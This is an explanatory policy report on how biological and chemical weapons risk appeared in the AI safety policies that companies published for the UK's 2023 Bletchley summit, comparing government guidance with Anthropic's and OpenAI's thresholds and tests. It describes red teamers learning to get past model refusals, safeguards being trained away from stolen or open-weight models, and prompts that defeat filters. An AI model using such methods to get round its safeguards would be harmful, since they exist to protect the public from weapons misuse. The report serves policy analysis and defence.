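# Biological and chemical weapons risk in the AI safety policies the UK requested before the Bletchley summit

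## What did the UK ask AI companies to publish before Bletchley?

In September 2023 Michelle Donelan, then the UK's Secretary of State for Science, Innovation and Technology, asked several leading AI developers to set out their safety policies. Most of the answers were published on 27 October, five days before the first AI Safety Summit opened at Bletchley Park. The government published a companion paper the same day, *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* (2023, "Emerging Processes" below), which lists practices that a safety policy might contain. Seven companies took part: Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI.

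The UK's request covered AI safety in general, from watermarks on AI-generated images to model theft. Biological and chemical weapons were one concern among many, and the companies seem to have been free to decide how much to write about them.

### Terms

The UK Government's *AI Safety Summit* (2023), an introduction to the event, defined "frontier AI" as general-purpose models that match or exceed the most advanced models of the day. Which models qualify changes as the technology advances. OpenAI's GPT-4 was a frontier model in autumn 2023 but has long since ceased to be one.

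Chem-bio misuse means using an AI model to help develop, obtain or use biological or chemical weapons. Companies often group these with radiological and nuclear weapons under the abbreviation CBRN, so a company can report on its "CBRN testing" without giving any biology results.

Uplift is how much more a person can do with a model than with the tools they already had, such as a search engine or a textbook. A model that recites facts from a standard microbiology course gives very little uplift, even if the facts sound dangerous, because anyone can look them up. Uplift therefore depends on the baseline as much as on the model. Amazon's *AI Safety Summit* (2023), the company's response to Donelan, used "access to the internet alone" as its baseline. OpenAI (2023) described red teamers putting the same questions to GPT-4 and to ordinary search engines.

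Red teaming is testing a model by acting as someone who wants to misuse it. The practice comes from computer security. Microsoft explained in its response that one attempt is never enough with a chatbot because the output varies from run to run, so a prompt that fails once may succeed the next time. A dangerous capability evaluation tests whether a model can do something that would cause serious harm if misused, such as give correct help with a step in making a pathogen. The two overlap a good deal, but red teamers tend to improvise, while an evaluation usually has fixed tasks and a score, so a developer can compare one model with the next.

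A risk threshold is a level of capability or risk, set in advance, that triggers a stated action such as tighter security or a halt to release. The UK called policies built on such thresholds "responsible capability scaling".

An open-weight model is one whose weights (the numbers it learns in training) anyone can download. Meta's Llama 2 was the best-known example in 2023. A developer that runs a model on its own servers can watch for abuse and cut off users. It can do neither when people run downloaded copies, and those users can remove the safeguards with further training.

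### From the letter to the summit

The weapons risks that ministers raised in public were mainly biological. In a written statement to Parliament on 19 September, the UK Government (2023) gave one example of the risks the summit would address, the spread of information that could undermine biosecurity. The UK Government's introduction to the summit listed misuse as the first of two main concerns, ahead of loss of control over advanced systems, and described a "bad actor" getting help from AI with biological or cyber attacks. Chemical weapons appear in neither text. In *UK Frontier AI Taskforce Update*, Donelan (2023) told a House of Lords committee chair that only governments can run evaluations on national security matters, because these require very sensitive knowledge and could get a private firm into legal trouble.

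Formal talks with other countries and with AI companies began on 4 September 2023. Donelan sent her letter that month, though the exact day is unclear. Google DeepMind (2023) dated the request to September, and the UK Government's press notice of 27 October, *Leading frontier AI companies publish safety policies*, dated it to "last month". The companies published their policies in October. Donelan's statement of 19 September discussed the summit, the Frontier AI Taskforce (the government's new team for testing advanced models) and regulation at some length, but did not mention the letter.

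Anthropic replied by letter on 5 October, at most five weeks after being asked, and later published the same answers as *Our response to the UK Government's internal AI safety policy enquiries* (2023). The government therefore had at least one company's full answers three weeks before it released Emerging Processes. AGORA, an online archive of AI policy documents, gives 20 October as the date of the response from Meta (2023) and 26 October as the date of OpenAI's.

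On 26 October the Prime Minister, Rishi Sunak, gave a speech on AI risk and announced an AI Safety Institute, a state body that would test new models. The UK Government published a discussion paper on the capabilities and risks of frontier AI the same day. The responses and Emerging Processes followed on 27 October, and the summit ran on 1 and 2 November.

### What the letter asked

The letter does not seem to be public. Neither the press notice nor the summit website links to it, although the UK Government's *Policy Updates* page on that website links to the companies' policies. A freedom of information release may include a copy, but none is easy to find.

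Amazon's response is the best substitute for the text of the government's request. Under each of its nine headings, Amazon printed a passage that reads like a question to the company, usually with the words "please describe". In one of them, the writer expects the policy to refer to "other parts of this submission", as someone requesting a submission would. Amazon did not say that the government wrote these passages, but it is hard to see who else could have.

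Here are the nine areas under the titles that the UK Government gave them on the page where it collected the policies, each with the gist of the matching question in Amazon's text:

1. Responsible capability scaling: how the company decides whether to develop and release more capable models, and in what conditions it would judge it unsafe to go on, or would disclose the risk to a government.
2. Model evaluations and red teaming: how it gauges what its models can do and what harm they could cause in real settings, misuse included.
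3. Model reporting and information sharing: what it shares about its models, with whom, in how much detail and for what purpose.
4. Security controls including securing model weights: how it guards its models, and the materials used to build them, against theft, damage and loss.
5. Reporting structure for vulnerabilities: how outsiders can report flaws they find after release, and how quickly the company deals with them.
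6. Identifiers of AI-generated material: what it does about deception and propaganda, for example through watermarks or rules of use.
7. Prioritising research on risks posed by AI: what research it carries out or supports, including by lending computing power or access to models.
8. Preventing and monitoring model misuse: how it watches for misuse after release, how it responds, and how it measures whether the monitoring works.
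9. Data input controls and audits: how it collects, curates and controls access to the data that goes into its models.

None of the nine questions mentions biological or chemical weapons, or CBRN. The second and eighth come closest because they ask about misuse, but they don't specify what kind. The first asks when a company would stop, but not which dangers would make it stop. If Donelan asked nothing else, a company could have answered them all properly without mentioning weapons, and those that discussed weapons chose to do so. The letter's covering text may have included more.

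In the version Amazon printed, the ninth question's concerns about data are privacy, copyright and bias. On the government's page of 27 October, the same area is about finding and removing training data likely to increase a model's dangerous capabilities. For chem-bio misuse, this second subject is the relevant one, because a developer might keep a model from learning how to make a pathogen more dangerous by leaving the relevant papers out of its training data. A company working only from the question had little reason to mention this, so its omission from a response is weak evidence about what the company was doing.

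### Seven areas or nine, six companies or seven

Google DeepMind opened its response by saying that Donelan had asked about "7 areas of safety and responsibility". Anthropic and Microsoft wrote of nine areas, the same number the government listed. Neither Google DeepMind nor the government appears to have explained the difference.

The number seven may come from how the government put its list together. In Emerging Processes, it started with responsible capability scaling, added six processes that many leading companies had voluntarily committed to at the White House in July 2023, and then suggested two more, on misuse and on data. An early version of the request may have lacked the last two, which would leave seven.

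The headings in the companies' responses suggest that the letter asked about misuse from the start. Google DeepMind's headings cover all nine subjects, including misuse and data, with vulnerability reporting and misuse monitoring under one heading and a closing section called "AI for Good". Google DeepMind, Meta and OpenAI also all used the phrase "post-deployment monitoring for patterns of misuse", whereas the government's published title is "preventing and monitoring model misuse". The three companies are unlikely to have chosen the same wording by chance, and they probably copied it from the letter. If so, the "7" is a slip or left over from an earlier count. The discrepancy matters little, since Google DeepMind answered on all nine subjects anyway.

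Sources differ on whether there were six companies or seven. The government named six in its press notice: Google DeepMind, Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft, Amazon and Meta. The Independent's *ChatGPT maker among AI firms to publish safety policies in transparency push* lists the same six. The government's page of collected policies and the summit website also include Inflection, a Californian start-up known for its chatbot Pi. MIRI's *Thoughts on the AI Safety Summit company policy requests and responses* (2023) also lists Inflection among the companies asked. It is a commentary of 31 October from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies the dangers of advanced AI. Most likely, the government asked seven companies, six were ready on 27 October, and it added Inflection's policy to the page afterwards.

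### A voluntary exercise

No law required companies to comply with the request. The government wrote in Emerging Processes that it had "encouraged" them to publish, and it presented the request as an example of its flexible approach to AI, which was to prefer broad principles to new statutes. The press notice contains no penalty for companies that declined or gave little detail. The government also said that Emerging Processes was not policy that anyone had to enact, that it was not mandating any particular combination of practices, and that companies were best placed to judge which practices applied to them.

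The companies also did not follow a common format. Anthropic gave each area its own web page, and OpenAI covered the topics in its own order. Microsoft asked readers to read its response together with OpenAI's, because the frontier models in its products came from OpenAI. Microsoft's *Progress with our AI commitments* (2023), a blog post of 27 October, presented the company's response largely as a progress report on promises it had made that July. Meta's entire answer on monitoring for misuse was "See response above", referring to its answer on reporting vulnerabilities. These differences make the seven texts awkward to compare, and a short answer may reflect how a company read the question as much as how it ran its business.

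The government linked to the policies on one page and left others to judge them, including the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence at Cambridge, which published scores. Ministers expected the new AI Safety Institute to continue the discussion through its research and its own tests of models. But in a letter to the Lords on the summit's second day, Donelan said the institute was not a regulator and would not determine regulation. She also conceded that safety research by developers had "no common standard in quality or consistency".

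## What did the government's document say about biological and chemical weapons?

The nine questions in the UK's request don't mention weapons. Emerging Processes mentions biological weapons or capabilities in three places and chemical weapons in one, and two more passages concern weapons of any kind. All of these mentions are in the explanatory text under four of the 42 practices, and no practice has weapons in its title.

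### The passages on weapons

The main passage is in the section on evaluations and red teaming, where the UK Government suggested that developers test their models for dangerous capabilities. It gave three examples: offensive hacking, deception, and help with "developing, designing, acquiring, or using biological, chemical, or radiological weapons". It illustrated the third with a model that helps users "troubleshoot" their efforts to produce biological weapons, but gave no illustration for chemical weapons. Troubleshooting is a good example because a model might be better at it than a textbook, which describes how a procedure should go but can't tell someone why their experiment failed. But the government did not suggest comparing the model with a textbook or a search engine. A developer that checked only whether its model answered dangerous questions, and never measured uplift, could fairly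 claim to have followed the advice.

The same section's general advice on outside testers is important for biology. The government suggested giving testers versions of the model without safeguards and letting them train the model further. A model that refuses a question about pathogens may still contain the answer, so testing the finished product measures its refusals as much as its knowledge. The government also said that tests involving national security may need a secure setting and officials with clearance.

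In the section on information sharing, the UK Government discussed whether developers should publish details of how they built a model, since these help others build something similar. Publishing them may do harm if the model has dangerous capabilities or could be modified to have them, and the government gave "biological capabilities or surveillance capabilities" as examples in brackets. It proposed giving the public summaries of test results and keeping the techniques for drawing out dangerous behaviour private. A company that wrote little about its biology tests could therefore cite the government's own caution, and outsiders would find it hard to tell whether the company was being cautious or had done few tests.

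The section on misuse proposes filtering what users type and what the model replies. Its examples are requests for advice on "building weapons" and instructions for doing so. It does not specify the type of weapon, so a filter that caught only questions about pipe bombs would fit the description. Filters for biology and chemistry are harder to build, because a vaccine researcher and a would-be poisoner may ask the same question. The UK Government acknowledged the general problem that the line between misuse and legitimate use can be unclear, and suggested that developers sample blocked messages to estimate how often the filters stop legitimate users.

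The most specific advice concerns training data. The UK Government suggested that developers search their data for material that might make a model more dangerous, "such as information about weapons manufacturing or terrorism", and bring in biosecurity experts, since a non-expert may not recognise what matters for a biological weapon. The document names a kind of specialist for biology only here, and names none for chemistry. Developers could remove any dangerous material they found, or use it to train the model to refuse related requests. The government acknowledged that a model may still work out or discover what its developer left out of the data. It also proposed checks on the data that customers use to adapt a model. The government's question about data, as Amazon printed it, did not mention dangerous material.

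### What is missing

Emerging Processes contains no threshold, test or safeguard specific to biology or chemistry. Its example of a risk threshold, which appears twice, is a level of risk from cyberattacks or fraud. The section on misuse opens with cyberattacks, disinformation and criminal activity, and goes on to fraud, online child sexual abuse and intimate image abuse. The list of ten research topics includes cybersecurity and crime but not biosecurity. A company that followed these examples would have written a policy mostly about cybercrime.

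The UK Government's discussion paper, published the day before, named biological and chemical weapons among the main misuse risks and discussed "dual use science" (research that can serve good or harmful ends) ahead of hacking. It described models that could tailor laboratory instructions to a user and had some ability to troubleshoot experiments. It also described biological design tools, specialised AI systems for designing proteins and other biological agents, and noted that chatbots could make these tools easier to use. Emerging Processes does not cover such tools because it is about general-purpose models. Its closest suggestion is that developers consider the risks of combining their model with other models or tools.

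The government did not explain why the practical document says so little about biological and chemical weapons. The UK Government's discussion paper suggests that weak evidence may have been one reason. Experts disagreed about how much AI would add to biological risk, the effect of existing systems was still limited, and studies had not yet controlled for what people could find by searching the web. Setting a threshold for uplift would have required that comparison. Fraud was easier to use as an example because it was already happening. Donelan's view that only governments can run tests on national security matters may also have contributed.

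### Responsible capability scaling, applied to biology

A developer could still apply the general practices to chemical and biological misuse. The most important come under responsible capability scaling. The UK Government's version has seven parts: assessing risks before building or releasing a model, setting thresholds, committing to specific safeguards at each threshold, fitting the safeguards to the stage of development, preparing to pause, sharing the details with governments and other companies, and making named people accountable.

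The government said thresholds should rest on "specific, testable observations", so that several observers with the same information would agree on whether a model had reached them. "The model significantly increases the risk of a biological attack" fails this standard because experts will disagree about whether an increase is significant. A usable threshold has to specify the people the model might help, the task, what they could do without the model, and how much better they must do with it.

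The UK Government also advised developers to guard against overshooting, which can happen when a model's abilities jump past a threshold between one test and the next. A buffer threshold is set at a lower level, so that developers act early and have safeguards in place before the model reaches the level that worries them.

The following example of how this might work for a biological risk uses an invented test and figures, because the document gives neither. Biosecurity experts write planning and troubleshooting tasks for volunteers who have a biology degree but no experience of dangerous pathogens. Half the volunteers use only a web browser, and half also use a version of the model without safeguards. The developer sets its threshold at a gap of 30 percentage points between the two groups' average scores, and its buffer at 15. At a checkpoint during training, the browser group averages 22%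 and the model group 41%.

1. The gap is 19 points, so the model has crossed the buffer but not the threshold. Anyone with the score sheets can check this.
2. The developer informs the relevant government authority and describes the safeguards it proposes.
3. It puts in place what it promised for this level, for example tighter security around the weights before staff use the model internally, filters built for biology, and identity checks on users.
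4. If the security is not ready, the developer pauses training. If only the filters are late, training can go on and the release waits.
5. The developer tests again with the safeguards switched on. Red teamers try to get the same help past the filters, and if they succeed easily, the developer adds more safeguards and repeats the test.
6. It reports the remaining risk to the government, releases the model to a small group first, and keeps testing after the wider release.

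Each step follows advice in Emerging Processes, but the developer has to supply the tasks, the volunteers, the comparison group and the numbers, so it could make the test as strict or as lenient as it liked.

Even a well-designed threshold leaves room for disagreement. With ten volunteers in each group, a gap of 19 points could well be chance, so two observers who agree on the size of the gap may disagree on whether the model gives real uplift. The UK Government accepted that no fixed set of tests was likely to catch every risk reliably, and suggested that developers also weigh expert forecasts and unexpected findings. That is sensible, but it is in tension with the first piece of advice, because outsiders can't check a developer's decision by arithmetic once it depends on more than the score.

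Companies have since written their own thresholds, but the difficulty remains. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes one from OpenAI for biology and chemistry. The threshold specifies the user, "anyone with a basic relevant technical background", and the baseline, which is the tools available in 2021. But it also requires the model's help to be "meaningful", and observers could disagree about what that means. Company frameworks still differ substantially in how they turn thresholds into tests, according to *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026).

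### Identity checks, withdrawal and open weights

Identity checks could partly solve the problem of telling a vaccine researcher from a poisoner. The UK Government suggested stricter checks for more dangerous models, and looser filters only for verified users at established companies, non-profits and universities. A developer could then block detailed virology for the general public but allow it for a known laboratory. However, confirming that someone works at a university reveals little about what they intend. The government also suggested that developers decide in advance when to report a user who may be trying to cause grave harm.

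The government proposed that developers be able to withdraw a model quickly or return to an earlier version in the worst cases. Developers would practise doing this and decide beforehand who can approve it. If someone posts a prompt that defeats a model's biology filters, withdrawing the model stops others from using the prompt, but people who have already copied the instructions it produced still have them. Withdrawal is therefore less useful against weapons than against harms such as disinformation, which build up over many uses.

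None of this works for an open-weight model. The UK Government's section on misuse covers only models that users reach through an API, an interface to a model on the developer's own servers. Developers who release the weights can still try to enforce their licence terms, but a licence is unlikely to deter someone making a weapon. In the worked example, the second test would have to use a copy of the model without its safeguards, because a determined user would have one, and the gap would return to 19 points. The developer's remaining options are testing the model before release, removing dangerous material from the training data, and not releasing the model.

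The government stopped well short of recommending that last option. It asked developers to acknowledge that some open-weight models may pose additional risks even after attempts to make them safe, since nobody can recall them and users may add dangerous capabilities. But it added that the benefits to researchers may outweigh the risks in some cases. It also advised developers to release models in small or reversible ways before irreversible ones. For biology, this second piece of advice is stronger, because a developer could watch how people use a model through an API before deciding whether to publish the weights.

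### The White House clause

The sentence on weapons in *Emerging Processes* appears to come from the voluntary commitments by seven companies that the Biden administration announced on 21 July 2023. The UK later asked the same seven companies for their safety policies. The White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023) lists the subjects the companies would cover in red teaming. The first is "bio, chemical, and radiological risks", including the ways AI systems can "lower barriers to entry for weapons development, design, acquisition, or use".

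| | White House, July 2023 | Emerging Processes, October 2023 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Weapons | Biological, chemical, radiological | The same three |
| Activities | Development, design, acquisition, use | The same four, in the same order |
| The danger | Lower barriers to entry | Assistance to users, such as troubleshooting |
| Force of the wording | Companies "will ensure" significant attention | Capabilities to test for "could include" these |
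| Models covered | More powerful than any then released | Equal to or better than the most advanced |
| Consequence of a bad result | None stated | General advice on thresholds, safeguards and pausing |

The two governments are unlikely to have independently listed the same four activities in the same order, or to have both left out nuclear weapons. Other items also appear on both lists, including models that copy themselves. The UK Government mentioned the July commitments but did not say it had borrowed any wording from them. Both texts may draw on an earlier draft by someone else, but the White House document is the most likely source.

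The UK document is weaker than the White House commitments of July in one respect. In July, the companies promised red-teaming, with independent experts, for every major public release within scope, and said it would give significant attention to biological and chemical weapons. The UK document, published in October, lists these weapons among the things a developer might test for. But it covers more models. Its definition of frontier AI includes models already on the market, while the White House commitments on particular models applied only to those more powerful than any yet released. GPT-4 and Claude 2 were therefore exempt, and a company could have kept its July promise in full and still had no biology results to show in October.

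Both texts call for some disclosure of results. The White House's introduction described a duty to assess biological risks and make the results public. In the detailed commitments, companies promised to report on dangerous capabilities only as far as they could responsibly disclose them.

Ee and O'Brien, in *Putting New AI Lab Commitments in Context*, a commentary for the Centre for the Governance of AI, pointed out that the American text did not explain how red-teaming results would affect a decision to release a model, or how companies would decide whether to publish a model's weights. Emerging Processes gives advice on both, so the UK went well beyond the White House on procedure. The UK also added the troubleshooting example and the advice on training data to what the White House said about the weapons themselves, and used a softer verb.

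### A menu for companies

The UK Government thanked nine organisations and four Oxford academics for comments, research questions and suggested practices. The organisations include the Ada Lovelace Institute, the Alan Turing Institute, RAND, the Centre for Long-Term Resilience and the Future of Life Institute. None of the nine focuses mainly on biosecurity, though RAND and the Centre for Long-Term Resilience work on it. The government did not record who suggested what.

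The government also showed the document to the companies before publication, but did not explain when they saw it or whether they asked for changes. They may have had no influence on the weapons passages. Anthropic had answered by 5 October, so the document probably did little to shape at least that response.

The UK government called its non-binding list of measures "a potential menu" and warned that some might prove unworkable or undesirable. On the page that collected the companies' policies, it described the list as an early contribution that would need regular updating.

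There is a reasonable case for this approach. Any figure for acceptable biological uplift in October 2023 would have been close to a guess, and a bad official figure might have been worse than none, since companies could have met it and stopped there. A detailed public test might also have revealed which steps in making a weapon are hard. In his speech that week, Sunak made the broader argument, doubting that governments could write sensible laws for something they did not yet fully understand (Ritchie, Anderljung and Rachman, 2025, *From Turing to Tomorrow*). Adam Leon Smith of BCS, the professional body for computing, was quoted in the UK Government's press notice as saying that the practices set "a new bar for research and development", though BCS had contributed to the document and so was not an independent judge of it.

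Later events give the approach some support. At the Seoul summit in May 2024, sixteen companies agreed to write policies of this kind. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a survey by an independent group that evaluates AI models, counts twelve companies that have published one. It is unclear how much the UK's list contributed to this, because the first such policy appeared in September 2023, before *Emerging Processes*.

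The argument against offering a menu of options is that each company can choose the ones it prefers. In the same speech, Sunak argued that the country should not rely on AI companies "marking their own homework", yet the government's document let them choose the test, the pass mark and the consequences of failing. In MIRI's commentary, Matthew Gray wrote that Microsoft's response did not mention biological risk. He also thought that free-form answers gave readers little to evaluate unless a company wrote something plainly foolish. Nate Soares, the commentary's main author, called the absence of independent risk assessments a glaring omission. Soares wanted an indefinite halt to progress towards smarter-than-human AI and would have found almost any voluntary scheme inadequate, but readers can accept his point about independent assessment without sharing that view.

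Some reviewers friendlier to the exercise also found parts of the list imprecise. Ó hÉigeartaigh, Lannquist and colleagues observed in *Rapid review finds leading AI companies are not meeting UK Government best practice* that every company they scored had met the practice of conducting safety research, and suggested that its wording might be too broad or vague. The practice of testing for dangerous capabilities could have the same problem, because a company might test well for hacking and leave out biology.

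Public authorities, rather than companies, could also set the numbers and still keep them flexible. The Tony Blair Institute's *Getting the UK's Legislative Strategy for AI Right* argues that Parliament should keep thresholds and evaluation metrics out of primary legislation because the technology changes so fast. It proposes that competent public authorities set them instead, under a law on frontier AI safety. The government moved some way in this direction in February 2024 when, as Ritchie and colleagues describe, it accepted that binding requirements on the most capable general-purpose systems might become necessary, though it considered existing arrangements sufficient for the time being.

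The government had good reasons in 2023 not to set a threshold for biological or chemical uplift, but these were much weaker reasons for not asking about the subject. It could have asked each company whether it tested for chemical and biological misuse, what it had found, and what result would stop a release, without setting a threshold itself. The same seven companies had accepted a clause naming these weapons three months earlier, so the question was unlikely to deter them.

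## What did Anthropic and OpenAI say about these weapons?

Of the seven responses, only Anthropic's and OpenAI's tied chemical or biological misuse to a risk threshold or to reported tests. Anthropic set a threshold, with biological weapons as its main example, but had no finished test for whether a model had crossed it. OpenAI reported results from weapons-related tests of two products without setting a threshold, so readers could not tell what result would have stopped a release.

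### Anthropic's safety levels

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy took effect on 19 September 2023, sixteen days before the company's letter to the government. *Responsible Capability Scaling*, the relevant page of Anthropic's response, mostly summarizes this policy, which covers only catastrophic risks. One source of these risks is deliberate misuse, and the page gives the example of terrorists or states using a model to create biological weapons. The other is a model that causes destruction by acting on its own, against its designers' intentions.

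Anthropic's policy sorts models into AI Safety Levels (ASLs), loosely based on the US government's biosafety levels for laboratories that handle dangerous organisms. The definitions below follow Anthropic's response to the UK, and the safeguards come from version 1.0 of the full policy (Anthropic, 2023).

| Level | Models at this level | Main safeguards |
| --- | --- | --- |
| ASL-1 | No meaningful catastrophic risk, such as a chess program or a language model from 2018 | None |
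| ASL-2 | Early signs of danger, such as bioweapon instructions that are too unreliable to use or no better than a search engine's | Security against opportunistic thieves, rules of use, training to refuse harmful requests |
| ASL-3 | A substantial increase in the risk of catastrophic misuse over search engines and textbooks, or low-level autonomy | Security against non-state thieves, red teaming by leading experts, automatic detection of misuse |
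| ASL-4 and above | Not yet defined | Not yet defined |

Anthropic wrote in its response that current language models, "including Claude, appear to be ASL-2". It also repeated the policy's central promise to pause the development of more capable models, or delay their release, whenever it could not meet the safety requirements for the next level.

Anthropic's full policy is more worrying than the summary it gave the government because it includes two judgements the summary left out. Anthropic estimated that, without safeguards, Claude 2, its best model at the time, could provide information about catastrophic misuse that was no more dangerous than what a search engine offers, and "sometimes" information that was hard to find elsewhere but too inconsistent to raise the risk much. The policy classed both kinds of information as ASL-2. Anthropic also saw a real risk that the next generation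 of models would reach ASL-3.

### What counted as ASL-3

Anthropic used "catastrophic" to mean something like thousands of deaths, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, that would not have happened without the model. Helping someone poison a dozen people would not have met that definition. The definition probably made the policy stricter about biology than about chemistry, because a disease, unlike a chemical, can spread from a small release.

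In its policy, Anthropic compared the model with the search engines and textbooks of 2023. It left out other companies' AI models to avoid what it called a "race to the bottom", in which each developer could excuse a dangerous model by pointing to a rival's. A model could drop back to ASL-2 if defences improved or the dangerous information became widely available in other ways.

Anthropic also focused on non-state attackers, such as terrorists and hackers, whom it expected models to help first. It excluded the ten or so groups with the resources or backing of a state. It counted what a model could do after extra work costing up to 1% of the cost of its original training, whether or not the released version would refuse. Someone who stole the model could train the refusals away for less than that.

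But the policy did not specify the task or the size of the improvement. A model reached ASL-3 if it "substantially" increased the risk, which falls short of the "specific, testable observations" that the UK government recommended. Anthropic gave no figures for assessing biological or chemical risk, but it did for autonomy, the other route to ASL-3. It described five sample autonomy tasks in detail, counted a task as passed if the model succeeded once in ten attempts, allowed about $1,000 of computing per attempt, and set the threshold at half the tasks.

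Anthropic's policy sets out a three-stage plan for weapons. The company would first work out who might attempt what kind of attack, then decide which new abilities would raise the risk of an attack past an acceptable level, and then design tests to give early warning of those abilities. It started with biology, through a written report and workshops with biosecurity experts, and expected to work with specialists in the other CBRN fields "in the near future". It was not yet publishing any of this work. It also admitted that experts disagreed at every stage, including about which attacks were plausible and how much extra risk was too much.

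Paul Christiano, a researcher who had advised Anthropic on its policy, praised it for naming a concrete set of results that would move a model to ASL-3, according to *On Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)*, an essay written some weeks after the summit. The policy named such results for autonomy but not for biological weapons. *Responsible Scaling*, a critique from the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), recommends a separate threshold for each type of risk, so that "biological misuse" doesn't share one with cyberattacks.

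At Bletchley Park, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that ASL-3 begins when models become "operationally useful" for catastrophic misuse in CBRN areas, as judged by experts in those fields (Amodei, 2023, *Dario Amodei's prepared remarks from the AI Safety Summit*). This test is easier to apply than "a substantial increase in risk", because a specialist can look at an answer and say whether it would help. But outsiders would still have to trust specialists chosen by Anthropic.

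### Testing and the promise to pause

Anthropic specified when it would test much more precisely than what it would test for. Its policy required tests for ASL-3 abilities each time a model's "effective compute" grew fourfold, including during training, and every three months to catch gains from better techniques. Effective compute is roughly the computing power that training would have needed if methods had not improved, so a more efficient method counts as extra computing power.

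Anthropic also aimed for a sixfold safety buffer. If warning signs first appear at some level T of effective compute, real danger should begin no earlier than 6T. In the worst case, a model shows no warning signs at a test just below T, and the next test comes just below 4T. When that second test finds the warning signs, the danger level is still 1.5 times the model's effective compute (6 divided by 4), which leaves some room for training to continue during the tests.

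The sixfold buffer works only if abilities grow fairly smoothly with computing power. *On Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* objects that this assumption is far too strong. For biology, a more basic difficulty is that the buffer has to be measured back from a known danger level. Anthropic had not yet defined that level in September 2023, so it could aim for a sixfold buffer but could not measure one.

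The policy then set out what would happen after a warning:

1. If the security required for ASL-3 was ready, Anthropic would switch it on and carry on training.
2. If it was not ready, Anthropic would pause training and investigate.
3. If the investigation found that the test had been too cautious, the company would write a new test, update the policy and resume.
4. If the model really was close to ASL-3, training would wait for the security.
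5. If the model had already passed ASL-3, staff would lock down the weights at once, and senior managers would consider deleting them.

If a released model turned out to be more capable than its tests had suggested, Anthropic said it would stop offering the model to new customers and look for serious risks among existing uses, but it expected that it would rarely have to withdraw the model altogether.

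The third step is the obvious weak point, since a company under commercial pressure could persuade itself that the test was wrong. *On Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* raises this worry but also defends the clause, on the grounds that people will avoid setting off an alarm if nobody can cancel a false one. The same essay quotes a harsher critic, Oliver Habryka, who argued that the policy named no real condition for stopping. Anthropic could install the listed security whenever it liked, so no discovery about a model's abilities would by itself keep training on hold. That seems right about training, since a dangerous result in biology would have made it harder to continue but would not have ruled it out.

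### What ASL-3 required before release

The rules for release were stricter. Before anyone inside or outside the company could use an ASL-3 model, world-class experts working with prompt engineers had to try to get seriously dangerous information out of it and fail. Anthropic required them to cover at least CBRN and cyber risks. It expected many dozens of hours on each topic from specialists in these threats, not students or general scientists.

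The testers would work with the model's safeguards switched on, to find out at this stage whether it could do harm in realistic conditions. Anthropic added that the work might include controlled experiments in which people with about as much expertise as real attackers would attempt tasks with or without the model, which would measure uplift directly.

At the summit, Amodei described a stricter requirement than the one in the written policy. He said that the released model "must never produce such information", even for the best experts, and that achieving this would take research breakthroughs. The written policy requires only that the testers fail to get information of a quality and frequency that would significantly help an attacker, so it allows an occasional leak.

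Several of the other ASL-3 measures would matter for biology:

- Automatic filters would look for attempts at catastrophic misuse, and Anthropic would go to the police or national security authorities in the most serious cases.
- Prompts and outputs would stay on file for at least 30 days.
- Anthropic would fix a newly discovered way round the safeguards promptly, for example within half the time an attacker would realistically need to cause a catastrophe.
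- A small group of vetted researchers might get access to risky biology abilities that ordinary users could not have, for instance for work on cancer.

Anthropic required the same red teaming for every form in which it offered a model, including downloadable weights. It noted that this test might be "difficult or impossible" for an ASL-3 model to pass once its weights were public. In effect, the policy came close to ruling out open-weight release for any model that could give real help with a biological weapon.

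### Anthropic's biology tests

Anthropic based its ASL-2 rating for Claude 2 partly on tests of a similar model. It had described this kind of work on 26 July 2023 in a blog post, *Frontier threats red teaming for AI safety*. Over six months, the company spent more than 150 hours with leading biosecurity experts, who tried to get harmful biological information out of its model, including help designing and acquiring weapons. They first defined which information was dangerous, how someone would have to combine it, and how accurate it would need to be. They used a secure interface without the monitoring that covers the public product, learned to get past the model's refusals in conversation, and helped develop scored tests.

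The model sometimes gave accurate, detailed, expert-level answers. Such answers were infrequent in most of the areas the experts studied, but not in all. Larger models did better, and Anthropic thought that access to tools would help them further. The company concluded that a model without safeguards could help someone misuse biology faster than they could with the internet alone, and do some things they otherwise could not. It described both effects as "likely small today, but growing relatively fast". It warned that serious risk might arrive within two to three years, or between July 2025 and July 2026.

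Anthropic also reported that fairly simple changes to training cut the number of harmful answers, and that filters made it harder to collect the long chain of correct answers that a weapon would require. It had already added both to its public model.

Anthropic's evidence is thin by the standard of its own later policy. A total of 150 hours over six months is about six hours a week, and Anthropic did not disclose how many experts took part, what they scored or which areas produced the worrying answers. It withheld these details as too sensitive, which is reasonable but means outsiders cannot check the findings. More importantly, the comparison with the internet seems to have been the experts' judgement, since Anthropic listed measuring the speed-up over a search engine among the experiments it still wanted to run. It also did not report any tests on chemical weapons.

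Anthropic's response to the government added very little. Its testing page, *Red teaming and model evaluations*, does not mention biology. It covers an outside evaluation of whether a model could copy itself and gather resources, some published research and a Stanford benchmark. It also reports that an unnamed third party had a contract to test for misuse "potentially relevant to national security", and refers readers to the response's research page for the company's priorities. Officials who read only the testing page would have learned less about biological weapons than from the public blog post ten weeks earlier, though Anthropic was also briefing governments privately.

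Anthropic's *Preventing and monitoring model misuse* describes a team that enforces the company's usage rules after a model is released. The team tracks violations, triggers automatic action when users cross certain limits, and sends difficult cases to human reviewers. These practices are sensible for any kind of abuse, whether it involves spam or poisons.

### OpenAI's tests of GPT-4

OpenAI's response is vaguer than Anthropic's about the future but more informative about tests already done. Help with CBRN weapons was first on its list of "frontier risks" for GPT-4. OpenAI reported that red teamers had examined the model in four "dual-use domains" (nuclear, radiological, biological and chemical weapons) to see whether it could supply the information needed to develop, acquire or spread such weapons.

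OpenAI concluded that access to GPT-4 was by itself "an insufficient condition for proliferation". But it also found that testers finished their research faster with GPT-4 than with ordinary search engines, in some cases by several hours and with no loss of accuracy. The company decided that the main danger was the model's ability to find public but obscure information quickly and explain it to a non-expert.

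These passages come almost word for word from OpenAI's *GPT-4 System Card*, the safety document released with the model in March 2023, so the government was reading seven-month-old results about a product already on the market. The system card also explains the first conclusion by noting that information alone is not enough to make a weapon, and that export controls and licensing often make the materials and laboratory equipment hard to get.

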